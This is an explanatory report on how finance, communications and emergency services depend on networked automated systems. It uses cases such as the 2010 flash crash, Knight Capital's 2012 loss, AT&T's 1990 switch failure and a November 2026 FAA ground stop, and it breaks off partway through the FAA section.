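# How finance, emergency response, communications and law enforcement depend on networked automated systems

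## What it means for essential services to depend on automated systems

Critical infrastructure means the services whose loss would quickly harm public safety, health or the economy. Electricity and water are familiar examples, but the term also covers stock exchanges, card payments, telephone networks, emergency call centres and police forces. Their operators rely on networked computers for much of the minute-by-minute running of these services. One program selects the path a phone call takes across a country. Another compares a card purchase with the customer's past spending and approves or declines it while the customer waits at the till. These decisions are so fast and numerous that people cannot watch most of them as they happen.

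A semi-intelligent system, as the term is used here, is a computer system that senses, decides and acts within a narrow task, using fixed rules or a learned model, without general understanding. Much of the software that essential services depend on is of this kind and has little in common with chatbots. A fraud filter, for example, receives the amount, place and time of a transaction. It cannot allow for the customer having travelled abroad unless someone has made travel one of its inputs. Danzig (2022), in *Machines, Bureaucracies, and Markets as Artificial Intelligences*, attributes this weakness to the basic design of such systems, which reduce reality to a few standard inputs and look for patterns in them without understanding the context that shaped them. He finds the same trait in two systems that societies relied on long before computers: bureaucracies, which work from forms, and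 markets, which work from prices.

### Which services count as critical

Governments define critical infrastructure by the harm that its loss or disruption would cause. A 2001 United States law covers systems and assets "so vital" that their loss would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, or public health and safety. Britain's test is major harm to essential services or significant harm to national security. The National Protective Security Authority's *Contact Us* page (2025) lists communications, data centres, finance and emergency services among the critical sectors, and includes the police under emergency services. The British government announced the addition of data centres in September 2024, as ITPro reported in *Data centers will now be classed as critical national infrastructure in the UK*.

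Listing critical infrastructure proved harder than defining it. *Critical Infrastructure* (2026), by the US Congressional Research Service, reports that the Department of Homeland Security's database of key assets grew from 160 entries in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, including petting zoos and water parks. San Francisco entered its whole light-rail system as one asset, while New York entered its subway stations separately. Dissatisfaction with this approach pushed American policy towards functions, such as whether electricity or network connections keep going when some of the equipment fails. Both approaches are still in use. Nick Andersen, the acting head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, has said that it will concentrate on the particular systems whose disruption would do most damage, according to GovCIO Media's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure*. Andersen also resisted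 calls to class AI itself as critical infrastructure, since he sees it as a product of the communications networks and data centres beneath it. But services can also depend on AI, as when a call centre uses a learned model to sort calls.

### Fixed rules, learned models and agents

Three generations of automated system now operate side by side, often within the same organisation. In the oldest, a person writes every rule in advance, such as "if the first phone line is full, send the call down the second." An engineer can read these rules and find a mistake, although this may take a long time when there are millions of lines of code.

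A learned model gets its behaviour from examples. To detect card fraud, for example, developers give it past transactions labelled honest or fraudulent, and an algorithm adjusts the model until its answers match the labels well enough. The model then scores new transactions. It may contain no readable rule to inspect. *AI and Critical Systems*, an engineering forecast from around 2020 by Laplante, Milojicic and colleagues, describes the result as a black box whose quality depends on its training data. Its survey of typical uses shows that AI then had a modest role in some sectors. For telephone networks, it lists detecting intruders and analysing failures, which involve monitoring the network but not necessarily controlling it.

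An AI agent is a system built around a general-purpose AI model that uses software tools to pursue a task over many steps. An operator might ask one to find out why a payment service has slowed down. The agent could read the logs, run a test, change a setting and check whether the change helped, without anyone writing out that sequence beforehand. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) distinguishes agency from autonomy, which people often confuse. Agency grows with the tools an agent has, while autonomy is how far its designers let it work without the user. An agent with dozens of tools has a lot of agency but little autonomy if it must ask before each step, whereas one that runs unsupervised all day with only a calculator has a lot of autonomy but little agency.

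The legal definition of AI does not follow these generations. The European Union's AI Act excludes software that only executes rules written by people. Yet the European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) count as AI some expert systems that reason from rules encoded by specialists. They also exclude a satellite network that uses machine learning to predict traffic and allocate bandwidth, on the ground that it performs about as well as older methods. Evidence that an AI system failed is therefore not enough to show that a learned model failed, and an account of an outage needs to establish the latter separately. A typing error in an ordinary routing rule can shut down a telephone network without any machine learning being involved.

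### Why operators delegate, and how far

The first reason to delegate work to automated systems is their speed and capacity. Danzig describes machines, markets and bureaucracies as inventions for handling information faster, in larger quantities and more accurately than a human mind can. Some services could not go back to human processing. If a bank sent every card purchase to a clerk, card payments would be too slow to be worth using. Automation can also lower costs and prevent routine errors, such as a tired clerk mistyping an account number. Laplante and colleagues expected AI to protect elderly customers from scams, flag components for replacement before they broke, and make ambulance dispatch more efficient and resilient. The paper offers these as predictions, and they are reasonable ones.

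The same advantages also raise concerns. A system fast enough to run a market can do serious damage before anyone notices, and a wrong rule applied to every transaction does more harm than one clerk's mistakes. The savings can create the most awkward problem, because they often come from cutting the people and spare equipment that would have kept the service going by hand if the system failed.

Delegation means leaving a decision to a system, and it comes in three degrees:

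- The system advises. A satnav proposes a route and the driver turns the wheel.
- The system acts unless a person objects. A subscription renews on its due date unless the customer cancels first.
- The system acts before a person could object. An airbag inflates during the crash.

Engineers have been developing finer scales of automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them back to Sheridan and Verplank, whose ten levels described how undersea equipment was operated remotely. Feng and colleagues use five levels for AI agents, each named for the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver, observer. An approver signs off only on specified risky steps, and an observer can do little more than monitor. Their main argument is that developers choose the level, and can make a very capable agent ask permission or let a crude one act without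 it.

A system's label may not match how it is used in the control room, though. According to the Commission's guidelines, recommendations become decisions once an organisation applies them automatically. Much the same happens informally when a tired operator accepts every suggestion on the screen. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) argued in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. A dispatcher who used to choose the ambulance now checks the computer's choice, which takes a different skill.

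The table shows the usual pattern in four sectors. Its times are rough order-of-magnitude estimates based on the pace of each task, not measurements.

| Sector | What is delegated | Usual degree | Time for a person to intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | Trading orders, payment fraud checks, credit scores | Trades and payments: acts before a person could object. Credit scores: advises, or decides where the lender applies them automatically | Fractions of a second for trades and payments; hours or days for many loans |
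| Communications | Choosing routes, steering traffic around faults, sharing out capacity | Acts before a person could object | Milliseconds to seconds |
| Emergency response | Sending calls to the right centre, ranking them, proposing a crew | Call routing: acts before a person could object. Ranking and dispatch: mostly advises | Seconds for routing; perhaps a minute for dispatch |
| Law enforcement | Searching shared databases, proposing face matches, forecasting crime | Mostly advises | Seconds or minutes at a roadside stop; days or weeks in an investigation |

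People who have time to intervene in an automated system's decision may not do so. A detective has days to question a facial recognition match, far longer than a trader has to question an automated order, but may still accept the match without question.

### Telling dependence from use

A service depends on a system if losing the system would push the service below an acceptable level. Services often use systems without depending on them in this sense. One way to test for dependence is to suppose that the system stops without warning and ask how much of the service would remain after one hour, one day and one week.

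If an ambulance control room lost its dispatch software, staff would spend the first hour writing incidents on cards and directing crews by radio, which would keep the service running, but more slowly. By the end of the day, a second shift would have arrived, perhaps with fewer people who had ever worked from cards, and crews would be waiting longer between jobs. After a week, this manual fallback would need extra staff every day, and the records that show managers which vehicles need servicing would be out of date. How well a control room works without its software depends on training and staffing as much as on the software itself, so two control rooms with the same product can get different results.

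If the trading program at a fully electronic stock exchange stops, all trading stops, but the harm after an hour may be small because most investors can wait. After a week it is serious. When emergency calls fail, the worst harm can come in the first minutes. The test therefore has to establish how much of the service is left at each point and how badly people need it by then. American practice has mostly recorded the size of the harm. According to the Congressional Research Service, nominations to the federal list of priority assets were scored on deaths, economic loss, the length of a mass evacuation and effects on national security. Such a score does not show how many hours manual work could hold off the harm after a computer stops.

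How much a service depends on an automated system can also differ from how much decision-making it delegates to that system. A bank's fraud filter acts without human review, but if it fails and the bank lets payments through without it, customers can still buy groceries and the bank absorbs more fraud for an afternoon. A digital map that shows a dispatcher where the crews are makes no decisions, yet a control room may be close to helpless without it.

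### How a networked service breaks

Many organisations no longer own the computers these systems run on and instead rent them from a cloud provider. The provider groups its data centres by geographical area into cloud regions, and a customer normally chooses which region or regions will run its software. Two companies that have never dealt with each other may use the same region without knowing it.

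A user's device needs a numerical address to reach any of those computers. The Domain Name System, or DNS, is the internet's address directory. It takes a memorable name, such as a bank's web address, and returns the number that machines use. If DNS does not return an address, most customers will be unable to reach the bank's computers, even if those computers are working.

DNS trouble is one example of a wider problem, in which equipment still works but the system directing it fails. Network engineers call the part of a network that decides how to direct traffic and resources the control plane, and distinguish it from the part that carries them. On a railway, the signalling would be the control plane and the track would do the carrying. When a control plane stops responding, the rest of the network can sometimes continue for a while on its last instructions, but it cannot adjust to a fault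 or a surge in demand. A wrong instruction may be worse, because every device that follows it goes wrong at about the same time.

A single point of failure is a component whose loss alone stops the service. The standard remedy is a spare, but a spare helps only if it can survive whatever disabled the original. Two call centres in different cities can both stop at once if they run the same faulty software. This is a common-mode failure, in which several systems fail together because they share a flaw or a supplier. In a cascade, systems fail one after another because each relies on the one before it. For example, a power cut can stop a telephone mast, which then cuts off a card terminal. Using different suppliers helps against a shared flaw, while batteries, local copies of data and the ability to work alone for a time help against a cascade.

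*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) applies the concept of systemic risk to AI from finance, where regulators have worried since at least the 1990s about losses passing along a chain of institutions. The paper describes two ways AI failures can spread. One model can underlie hundreds of applications, so that its errors appear in all of them, and separate models can fail together because their developers used similar data or designs. The second case is easier to overlook because a buyer with two suppliers may believe the risk has gone.

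### How the subject entered writing on AI risk

*Relying on the Kindness of Machines* (Eshelman and Derrick, 2015), published in a US military journal, made an early link between these services and AI risk. It observed that information technology already managed military resources and financial systems worldwide, and that technology served critical functions in the response to natural disasters. The paper used this point to introduce a different concern, about goal-driven agents that might work against people. But a society can also come to rely on linked computers that only connect calls or process payments.

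Regulation only partly accounts for where a system is used. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. Hacker and colleagues object that such a threshold can miss smaller systems embedded deep in critical infrastructure, where a system's position matters more than its size. The Act's *Annex III* does classify AI by use. Its high-risk list includes AI that serves as a safety component in critical digital infrastructure, scores people's creditworthiness (except to detect fraud), sorts emergency calls or dispatches crews, or performs certain police tasks, such as judging the reliability of evidence. The duties attached to this list will apply from 2 December 2027, after a postponement described in Bayern Innovativ's *EU Postpones AI Regulations for Critical Infrastructure*.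 They will cover only systems that meet the legal definition of AI, so a dispatch program that only executes fixed rules falls outside the Act even if a city relies on it completely.

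## Finance: automated trading, payments and lending decisions

Much of the automation in finance is decades old and runs on fixed rules. The European Systemic Risk Board is the EU body that watches for threats to the whole financial system. ESRB (2025), a report by its scientific advisers, describes AI as the latest in a long line of innovations that includes the cash machine and the electronic trading platform. The time available for a person to intervene differs between trades, payments and loans, and between stages of a single order.

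### From a sell order to a finished trade

Suppose a pension fund wants to sell a million shares. Offering them all at once would push the price down, so the fund's trader uses an execution algorithm, a program that splits a large order into small ones and submits them over minutes or hours. The trader first chooses the settings, such as the lowest acceptable price. That is the best time for a person to catch an error, because no shares have been sold yet.

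A broker's computer checks each small order against limits on size, price and credit, and a routing program then picks an exchange. The order goes to the exchange's matching engine, the computer that holds all the current offers to buy and sell and pairs them up. Most engines take the best price first and, among equal prices, the earliest offer. Orders move too fast for anyone to review them individually, so people can intervene only by stopping many at once. The trader can cancel the remaining orders, the broker can cut off a client, or the exchange can halt trading in a share.

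After the match, a clearing house stands between the buyer and seller so that neither loses if the other defaults. It adds up what each member owes and collects margin, a deposit against losses. In the United States, shares and cash change hands one business day after the trade. Staff have hours to deal with problems then. An exchange can still cancel trades made at plainly mistaken prices, but nobody can reverse a sale just because the decision to sell was a bad one.

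### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and recovered most of the loss within about half an hour. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates shares, reconstructed the episode in a joint report that September.

Investors were already nervous about Greek debt. At 2:32 pm a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The E-mini is a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The company had set its execution algorithm to sell an amount equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, with no limit on price or time.

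That rule created a feedback loop. The first buyers included high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and avoid holding much for long. They soon wanted to sell what they had bought, and with few other buyers, they sold largely to one another. In one 14-second stretch they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. These trades counted as volume, so the fund's algorithm sold faster. If 10,000 contracts trade in a minute, a 9% rule allows 900 sales. If traders pass the same contracts around until volume reaches 30,000, the rule allows 2,700, even though no new buyer has arrived.

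The E-mini fell more than 5% in under five minutes. At 2:45:28 a safety feature at CME, the Chicago exchange group, paused trading for five seconds. Buyers returned and the price began to recover. CME's markets later stopped for hours in 2025, after a data centre's cooling failed.

The trouble had already spread to individual shares. Many firms' trading programs had paused automatically because prices were moving so sharply, and staff had to decide whether to trust the data and resume trading. Some firms withdrew from the market. Pausing protected each firm, but the combined effect was to remove the buyers. Some sell orders were then matched with stub quotes, which are placeholder offers to buy, some as low as a cent, that dealers never expected anyone to accept. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those moments earlier.

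CME disputed the regulators' account of the trigger, arguing that the fund's orders were too small a share of the market to have caused the fall. Prosecutors later charged Navinder Sarao, a British trader who had been active that day, and he pleaded guilty to spoofing, which means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them. How much he contributed to the crash is still disputed. Neither explanation requires machine learning. The fund's algorithm followed a one-line volume rule, and the regulators did not attribute the crash to learned models.

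### Knight Capital's forgotten code

Knight Capital, a large US broker, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012 because of a fault within the firm itself. The SEC's order of October 2013 describes how it happened.

Knight was updating its order router for a new New York Stock Exchange programme. Its engineers reused a flag (a yes-or-no marker on each order) that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had left the code in place. A technician then missed one of the router's eight servers when copying over the new software, and Knight did not require a colleague to check the work.

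When the market opened, flagged orders reached the eighth server and switched Power Peg back on. The function split a customer's order into smaller ones and was supposed to stop once the full order was filled. But in 2005 Knight had moved the part of the code that counted completed trades and had not retested Power Peg, so the server kept sending orders. From 212 customer orders, Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold about $3.15 billion of others that it did not own.

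Knight's staff had chances to stop this. Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent them 97 emails that mentioned Power Peg and an error, but the firm had not designed these messages as alerts and nobody acted on them. During the crisis, engineers guessed that the new software had caused the problem and removed it from the seven servers where it was working. Flagged orders then activated Power Peg on those servers too, which increased the losses. The whole loss resulted from old code and a missed server, and no learned model was involved.

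### What circuit breakers and pre-trade checks changed

The flash crash led to new rules on circuit breakers, which halt or limit trading when prices move too far, and on pre-trade controls, which check each order before it reaches the exchange.

| US safeguard | What sets it off | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Single-share price bands, phased in from 2013 | The price reaches the edge of a band around its recent average, typically 5% either way for large companies | No trades outside the band; a five-minute pause if the price stays at the edge for 15 seconds |
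| Market-wide halts, revised in 2013 | The S&P 500 falls 7%, 13% or 20% below the previous day's close | A 15-minute halt at the first two levels (except late in the day); trading ends for the day at the third |
| Market access rule, in force from 2011 | An order breaks the broker's credit or size limits, or looks like a mistake | The broker's computer rejects it |
| Ban on stub quotes, from December 2010 | A dealer's quote is too far from the market price | The exchange does not accept it |

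The old market-wide halt required a 10% fall in the Dow Jones index, which the flash crash did not quite reach. At its lowest point that day, the S&P 500 was down more than 8%, enough to trigger the first halt under today's rules.

Knight's collapse came after the market access rule had taken effect. The SEC fined the firm $12 million after finding that its controls did not meet the rule, because Knight had no check that compared the orders leaving its router with the orders coming in. A rule of this kind therefore depends on how well each broker builds its own checks. In 2014 the SEC also adopted Regulation SCI, which requires exchanges and clearing houses to test their systems and report failures, but it does not cover ordinary brokers like Knight.

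Price limits also have drawbacks. On 24 August 2015, a turbulent morning set off more than 1,200 pauses in individual shares and funds, and traders struggled to value funds when some of the shares inside them had stopped trading. In the lecture slides *Artificial Intelligence*, Danielsson (2026), an economist at the London School of Economics, warns that fast AI traders could interact with circuit breakers in ways that amplify a disruption, though he presents this as a possibility rather than a finding. The usual argument for a pause is that buyers need time to notice a bargain, and the five-second pause at CME supports it.

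### A card payment, and a bad Monday at JPMorgan Chase

When a shopper taps a card, the terminal sends the request to the shop's bank, which passes it through a network such as Visa or Mastercard to the bank that issued the card. The issuing bank's computers confirm that the card is genuine and that the account has enough money. A fraud filter, often a machine-learning model, then scores how likely the purchase is to be fraudulent. If the score is too high, the bank declines the payment or asks the customer to confirm it by phone. The terminal usually receives an answer within a second or two.

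In that time only the customer can intervene, because the bank's fraud analysts see suspicious cases later. The money usually moves a day or more after the purchase, once the network has calculated what each bank owes, and customers can dispute a charge for weeks. A fraudulent payment can therefore often be reversed, but a refund does not help a traveller whose card fails at a petrol station at midnight.

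Card systems have some automatic fallback. If a card issuer's computers go down, the network can approve purchases for it under preset rules, and some terminals can accept small payments offline. Replacing the network itself would be much harder. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) gives Visa and Mastercard as examples of services with so few suppliers that the failure of one could threaten the wider system.

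A failure at a single bank can also affect people who do not bank there. On Monday 16 November 2026, customers of JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank by assets, had trouble for hours with logins, withdrawals and transfers, including at some branches. The bank blamed a "software bug in on-premise hardware systems" (computers at its own sites) in a statement quoted in Asianet Newsable's *Why Are US Banks Reporting Outages?* (2026). It reported no evidence of a cyberattack. An FBI official traced the problem to a software release earlier that day, according to a Fox Business report cited in Outlook India's *JPMorgan Chase Outage*. That account is second-hand, but a faulty release would fit the bank's explanation.

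Customers of Bank of America, Wells Fargo and other banks also reported problems on an outage-tracking website, but a Chase spokesman said other banks' payments slowed only when they involved Chase, according to Business Standard's *What we know about the online banking disruption affecting US customers*. Zelle, a service for sending money between accounts at different banks, kept running, but its users had the same trouble paying Chase customers. By evening, transactions were posting normally.

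Neither the bank's statement nor the official's reported account involves a learned model. *Tech outages are piling up. Could AI make them the new normal?*, an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, covered the outage alongside several others that week, at Microsoft, Apple and elsewhere. It reported that the companies and the government denied the outages were linked. JPMorgan gave the reporters no further detail, so outsiders cannot tell how the bug got into the software.

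The bank's shares slipped only about 0.15% overnight, but the same fault could have done far more damage in a financial crisis. Danielsson points out that when markets are under stress, people may take a missing payment as a sign that the bank has run out of money. He is writing about cyberattacks, but the point also applies to software faults, because a depositor who sees a transfer vanish cannot tell whether a hacker or a bug is to blame.

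### Loans that go wrong while the system stays up

Lending leaves much more time for human judgement. A lender's software collects the application and the borrower's credit history, and a model turns them into a score. The lender approves applications with high scores, declines those with low scores and sends the rest to an underwriter, a member of staff who assesses loans. The lender can widen or narrow this middle band to change how many applications a person sees. Staff can stop a loan before the money goes out, and an applicant can ask them to reconsider a refusal.

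A credit model can fail without anyone realising that it should be stopped. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) gives an invented example of a lender that gradually moves into a new group of customers. Its model still scores every application on time, but the scores fit the new borrowers less and less well. Shelby calls this silent degradation. The problem is familiar to anyone who has used a statistical model on people unlike those in its training data.

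British rules require financial firms to set an impact tolerance for each important service, which is the greatest disruption they could accept. A firm that measures disruption only in hours of downtime will not detect a problem with a credit model that stays online but gives inaccurate scores. Shelby proposes that firms also track how far new applicants differ from earlier ones and how well scores predict repayment, and decide in advance how much error counts as a failure. Checking scores against repayment is slow because loans take months to go bad. It also can't identify applicants who were wrongly rejected, because the lender never learns whether they would have repaid.

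### How much of finance uses AI

Discussions of AI in British finance usually start from a survey published in November 2024 by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms' conduct. Shelby was still using it in July 2026. About three quarters of firms already used AI, and another tenth planned to within three years. Foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, accounted for roughly a sixth of uses. Some automated decision-making was involved in 55% of uses, but only 2% were fully autonomous.

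That 2% is a share of AI uses, not of decisions. A bank might have 50 uses of AI, of which only a card-fraud filter runs without a person. Fully autonomous systems would then make up 2% of its uses. But if the filter checks 10 million purchases a day, while each of the other 49 uses helps staff with 1,000 decisions, more than 99% of the decisions would be made without a person. This share cannot be calculated from the survey for British finance. The survey also leaves out trading and payment programs that follow fixed rules and do not count as AI.

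EU figures look lower than Britain's. ESRB reproduces a spring 2023 survey of 85 EU banks, in which most neither used AI for the tasks listed nor planned to soon. Those that did mostly used older methods such as decision trees and regression, and very few used language models. ESRB cautions that such figures date quickly, although it found similar results in the banking regulator's 2024 data. Part of the gap with Britain probably comes from the questions, because the British headline figure counts any firm with at least one use, while the EU survey asked about one task at a time. In a 2024 survey by the EU's insurance regulator, half of insurers used AI in non-life business, such as car or home cover, and 24% used it in life insurance. Asset managers used AI mainly to support human investment decisions. The few funds that advertised their use of AI had performed no better or worse than their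 rivals.

### Why similar models act alike

Similar trading strategies can make investors sell at the same time even without AI. Portfolio insurance, a strategy in which large investors sold as prices fell, contributed to the 1987 stock market crash. In August 2007, funds that had independently adopted similar mathematical strategies all tried to exit them at once. Danielsson treats both events as forerunners of what he expects from AI, which is that institutions using the same few models and buying data from the same few vendors will see the same risk at the same moment. If they all sell, few buyers remain, and the price falls further than the news justifies.

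Computer scientists call reliance on the same system a monoculture. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan model two firms competing for staff. Each can rank applicants with its own recruiters or with a shared algorithm that is more accurate than either firm's recruiters. The algorithm looks like the better choice to each firm separately. But if both use it, the firm that picks second works from a list with the same mistakes, whereas its own recruiters might have spotted someone the algorithm had underrated. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that both firms can choose the algorithm and make worse hires between them than if neither had. Their theorem applies to a simplified market and doesn't show how often this harm occurs. Lenders that share a credit model could face the same problem, and a creditworthy borrower whom the model misjudges could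 be refused by all of them.

In a financial crisis, institutions also respond to one another. Danielsson starts from the idea that a bank pursues profit on perhaps 999 days out of 1,000 and survival on the remaining day. When a shock hits, holding assets is better than selling them if the shock will pass, and buying more may even be profitable. But if other banks are about to sell, the safest course is to sell first, since each sale lowers the price for the next seller. Economists call this a strategic complementarity, meaning that an action becomes more worthwhile as more others take it.

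Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, build a game-theoretic model and conclude that AI makes crises faster and more severe. AI systems can end up selling together without communicating, because each can treat the others' trades as information. They may also all decide to hold, which calms the market. Speed matters because the authorities are slower. In Danielsson's timeline, programs react within seconds and banks start to pull back their money within minutes or hours, while official support takes days or weeks to have an effect.

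Shared errors are hard to see from inside one bank, as some simple arithmetic shows. Suppose two banks each make a serious error on 5% of days. Correlation measures how far their errors coincide, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they always fall on the same days. The chance that both err on a given day is 0.05² + correlation × 0.05 × 0.95:

| Correlation | Days on which both err | In a 250-day trading year | Chance that the second bank errs when the first does |
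|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | Less than one | 5% |
| 0.2 | About 1.2% | Three | 24% |
| 0.5 | About 2.6% | Six or seven | About 53% |

Each bank has the same 5% error rate in every row, so a supervisor who examined the banks separately could miss a tenfold rise in the number of days when both make errors.

Kikuchi (2026), in *The Innovation Tax*, offers a formula for how shared AI might raise that correlation between two banks, *i* and *j*, at time *t*:

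Corr(AI)ᵢⱼ,ₜ = Corr(baseline)ᵢⱼ,ₜ + δ × Dᵢ,ₜ × Dⱼ,ₜ × VendorOverlapᵢⱼ

The baseline is the correlation the banks would have anyway, for instance because interest rates affect both. Each D is 1 if that bank has adopted generative AI and 0 if not. VendorOverlap ranges from 0 for different suppliers to 1 for the same ones, and δ (delta) is the extra correlation when both banks use AI from the same suppliers. With a baseline of 0.2, a δ of 0.3 and full overlap, the correlation between two banks that use AI rises to 0.5, which moves them from the second row of the table to the third.

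The 0.3 is made up for illustration, and Kikuchi gives no real value. He assumes that δ is positive but never estimates it, and he has no data on which banks share suppliers. He finds that US banks earn more when banks of similar size mention AI in their regulatory filings, and that the effect is much stronger among large banks, which he therefore calls "algorithmically coupled". His evidence does not support that conclusion. Similar banks can prosper together because they have similar customers and loans, and his search terms included phrases as broad as "digital transformation". Even a real effect on profits would not show that the banks' models make the same mistakes.

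Neither Kikuchi nor ESRB compares the decisions of several banks' models on the same day, which would be better evidence. ESRB links the uniformity of AI models to four of the five sources of financial instability it considers, but it does so by reasoning and makes no claim about how strong the links are. It also reports that the top four suppliers of financial risk-management software hold more than half the market. That figure is rough and comes from a sales-data company, but it suggests that shared tools were common before generative AI. ESRB finds that flash crashes have so far done limited damage, with prices recovering quickly and few institutions affected.

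The seriousness of this risk depends partly on what banks use AI for. A shared customer-service chatbot is unlikely to start a panic, but a shared model that decides when to sell assets or hoard cash might. Danielsson says that bank treasuries, the departments that manage a bank's cash and funding, are already among the largest users of AI in banking. In the European data in ESRB, the top uses are customer support, fraud and money-laundering checks, and customer profiling. But the 2023 questionnaire did not list treasury work as a separate task, so the data don't show whether he is right.

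## Communications: networks that route and reconfigure themselves

A card payment crosses several companies' networks before the till receives a response. Routers, the computers that pass data from one link to the next, set the payment's path automatically by exchanging messages. They change the path when a cable breaks, so customers never notice most breaks. Routers follow fixed rules, many of them decades old. The messages they exchange can also spread a fault from one router to all the others.

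### How routers agree on a path

A company might have three routers on its network, in Leeds, Birmingham and London. Engineers have given each link a weight, with lower weights for faster links. The direct link from Leeds to London has a weight of 10, and the two links through Birmingham have a weight of 6 each. Traffic from Leeds to London takes the direct link, because 10 is less than 12, until a digger cuts that link's cable.

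1. The Leeds and London routers stop receiving each other's "hello" messages. Under OSPF, a common set of routing rules, a router typically sends one every 10 seconds and gives up on a neighbour after 40 seconds of silence. Many operators add faster detection that works in milliseconds.
2. Both routers tell their remaining neighbours that the link has gone. The neighbours pass the message on until every router has a copy, a process called flooding.
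3. Each router corrects its map of the network and recalculates the cheapest paths.
4. The Leeds router starts sending London traffic through Birmingham.

People set the link weights beforehand and can read the logs afterwards, but they take no part in the decision. The system's weakness is that every router has to process every update. If a damaged link keeps failing and recovering, routers across the network have to recalculate repeatedly. An old or overloaded router may become too busy to send its hello messages, so its neighbours mark it as down and flood the network with more updates. Engineers therefore make routers wait between recalculations, which protects the network but slows its response to real faults.

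Separate companies exchange routes through the Border Gateway Protocol, or BGP, rather than sharing full maps of their networks. Each network announces the blocks of addresses it can reach, and its neighbours decide whether to use the route and pass it on. The original version of BGP had no way to check whether an announcement was true. In February 2008 Pakistan Telecom tried to block YouTube inside Pakistan by announcing a false route to it. The announcement leaked to a larger network, which passed it on, and routers correctly following their rules sent much of the world's YouTube traffic to Pakistan for about two hours.

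### Changing thousands of devices at once

Routers adapt to faults by themselves, but they also need new software, security settings and links. A large operator has too many devices for engineers to log in to each one. Instead, management software records how every device should be set up, generates the settings from a template, and sends them out. This prevents the typing errors people make when configuring a thousand routers by hand, but an error in the template can reach all thousand within minutes.

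Operators usually guard against faulty changes by updating a few devices first, monitoring them, and automatically reversing the change if problems appear. This fails if the software applies the change to more devices than intended. On 2 June 2019, Google's maintenance automation shut down network control software in several locations instead of one. The routers kept following their last instructions for a few minutes, then withdrew their routes, and the remaining links were congested for more than four hours. Faulty changes that spread automatically also contributed to later outages at AWS, Cloudflare and Microsoft.

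*Evolve or Die* (Govindan et al., 2016), a study by Google engineers of more than 100 serious failures in the company's networks, found that a large number happened while a person or program was carrying out a management operation. Operators can't avoid this risk by leaving networks unchanged, because equipment wears out and attackers find new flaws.

### AT&T, January 1990

The best-known case of a network spreading its own fault is AT&T's failure of 15 January 1990. For about nine hours, roughly half the calls on the company's American long-distance network did not go through. The network connected calls through 114 large computers called switches, each of which could route calls around a neighbour that was out of service.

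That afternoon a switch in New York developed a minor fault and reset itself, which took a few seconds. As designed, it signalled neighbouring switches to stop sending it calls. When it recovered, it began sending out calls again. Software that AT&T had installed the month before made the neighbouring switches treat the first of these calls as a sign that the switch was back and update their records.

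The new software had a flaw caused by one misplaced instruction among many thousands of lines. If a second call message arrived within about a hundredth of a second of the first, while a neighbour was still updating its records, the program overwrote some of its own data. The neighbour detected the damaged data and reset itself. A few seconds later it recovered and started sending calls, which triggered the same failure in some of its own neighbours.

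Such a chain grows or dies out depending on how many resets each recovery causes. If, for illustration, each recovering switch causes an average of 1.5 others to reset, one reset leads to more than seven in the fifth round. If the average is 0.5, the chain soon ends. The average would have depended on traffic, because two messages were more likely to arrive close together when the network was busy. This also helps to explain why AT&T's tests missed the flaw, and why its engineers could steady the network that night by reducing message traffic between switches. They then went back to the older software.

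AT&T had plenty of spare switches and routes, but all 114 switches ran the same program. The outage was therefore both a common-mode failure and a cascade that spread through the recovery procedure, and it involved no learned model.

### The FAA ground stop of 13 November 2026

Air traffic controllers depend on a telephone-era network too. They talk to pilots by radio and follow aircraft on radar, and the network carries these signals between distant sites and the control centres, as Scribner (2026) explains in *What we know about what caused the FAA's nationwide ground stop*. In the United States, the contractor L3Harris owns and runs this network for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). It had been installing Juniper routers in place of 2001 Cisco models that the FAA was supposed to have replaced in 2006, according to The Straits Times' *US probes why a router installation sparked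 mass flight grounding*.

On Friday 13 November 2026, an L3Harris technician was installing one of these routers at a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas. At about 3:30 pm Eastern time, the network began receiving about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, according to FAA figures reported by MeriTalk. A modern router should handle that rate easily, but it destabilised the older equipment. Radio and radar signals became unreliable at 17 of the 22 en-route centres, which direct aircraft at high altitude. Controllers saw problems on both their main and backup lines.

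The FAA ordered a nationwide ground stop, which keeps aircraft from taking off. About 3,500 aircraft already in the air landed safely. The network never failed completely, and medical, police and military flights continued. L3Harris blocked El Dorado and a radar site in Amarillo, Texas, where it had installed another new router about three weeks earlier. Traffic then resumed at 8:15 pm. It was the longest nationwide ground stop since the attacks of 11 September 2001. The FAA counted about 12,462 cancelled flights that day, though it did not blame the ground stop for all of them.

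An ordinary radio fault is much easier to deal with. Scribner cites FAA guidance that switching to a backup radio system seldom takes more than 60 seconds. In this case the trouble was in the network that linked many sites, and it came and went.

### Why the official explanations differ

Three explanations emerged in three days. On 30 November, L3Harris blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, which a recent switch from copper wire to fibre on one circuit had made worse. Hanson (2026), in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*, reports that the company asked the router's manufacturer for a software change as the lasting fix.

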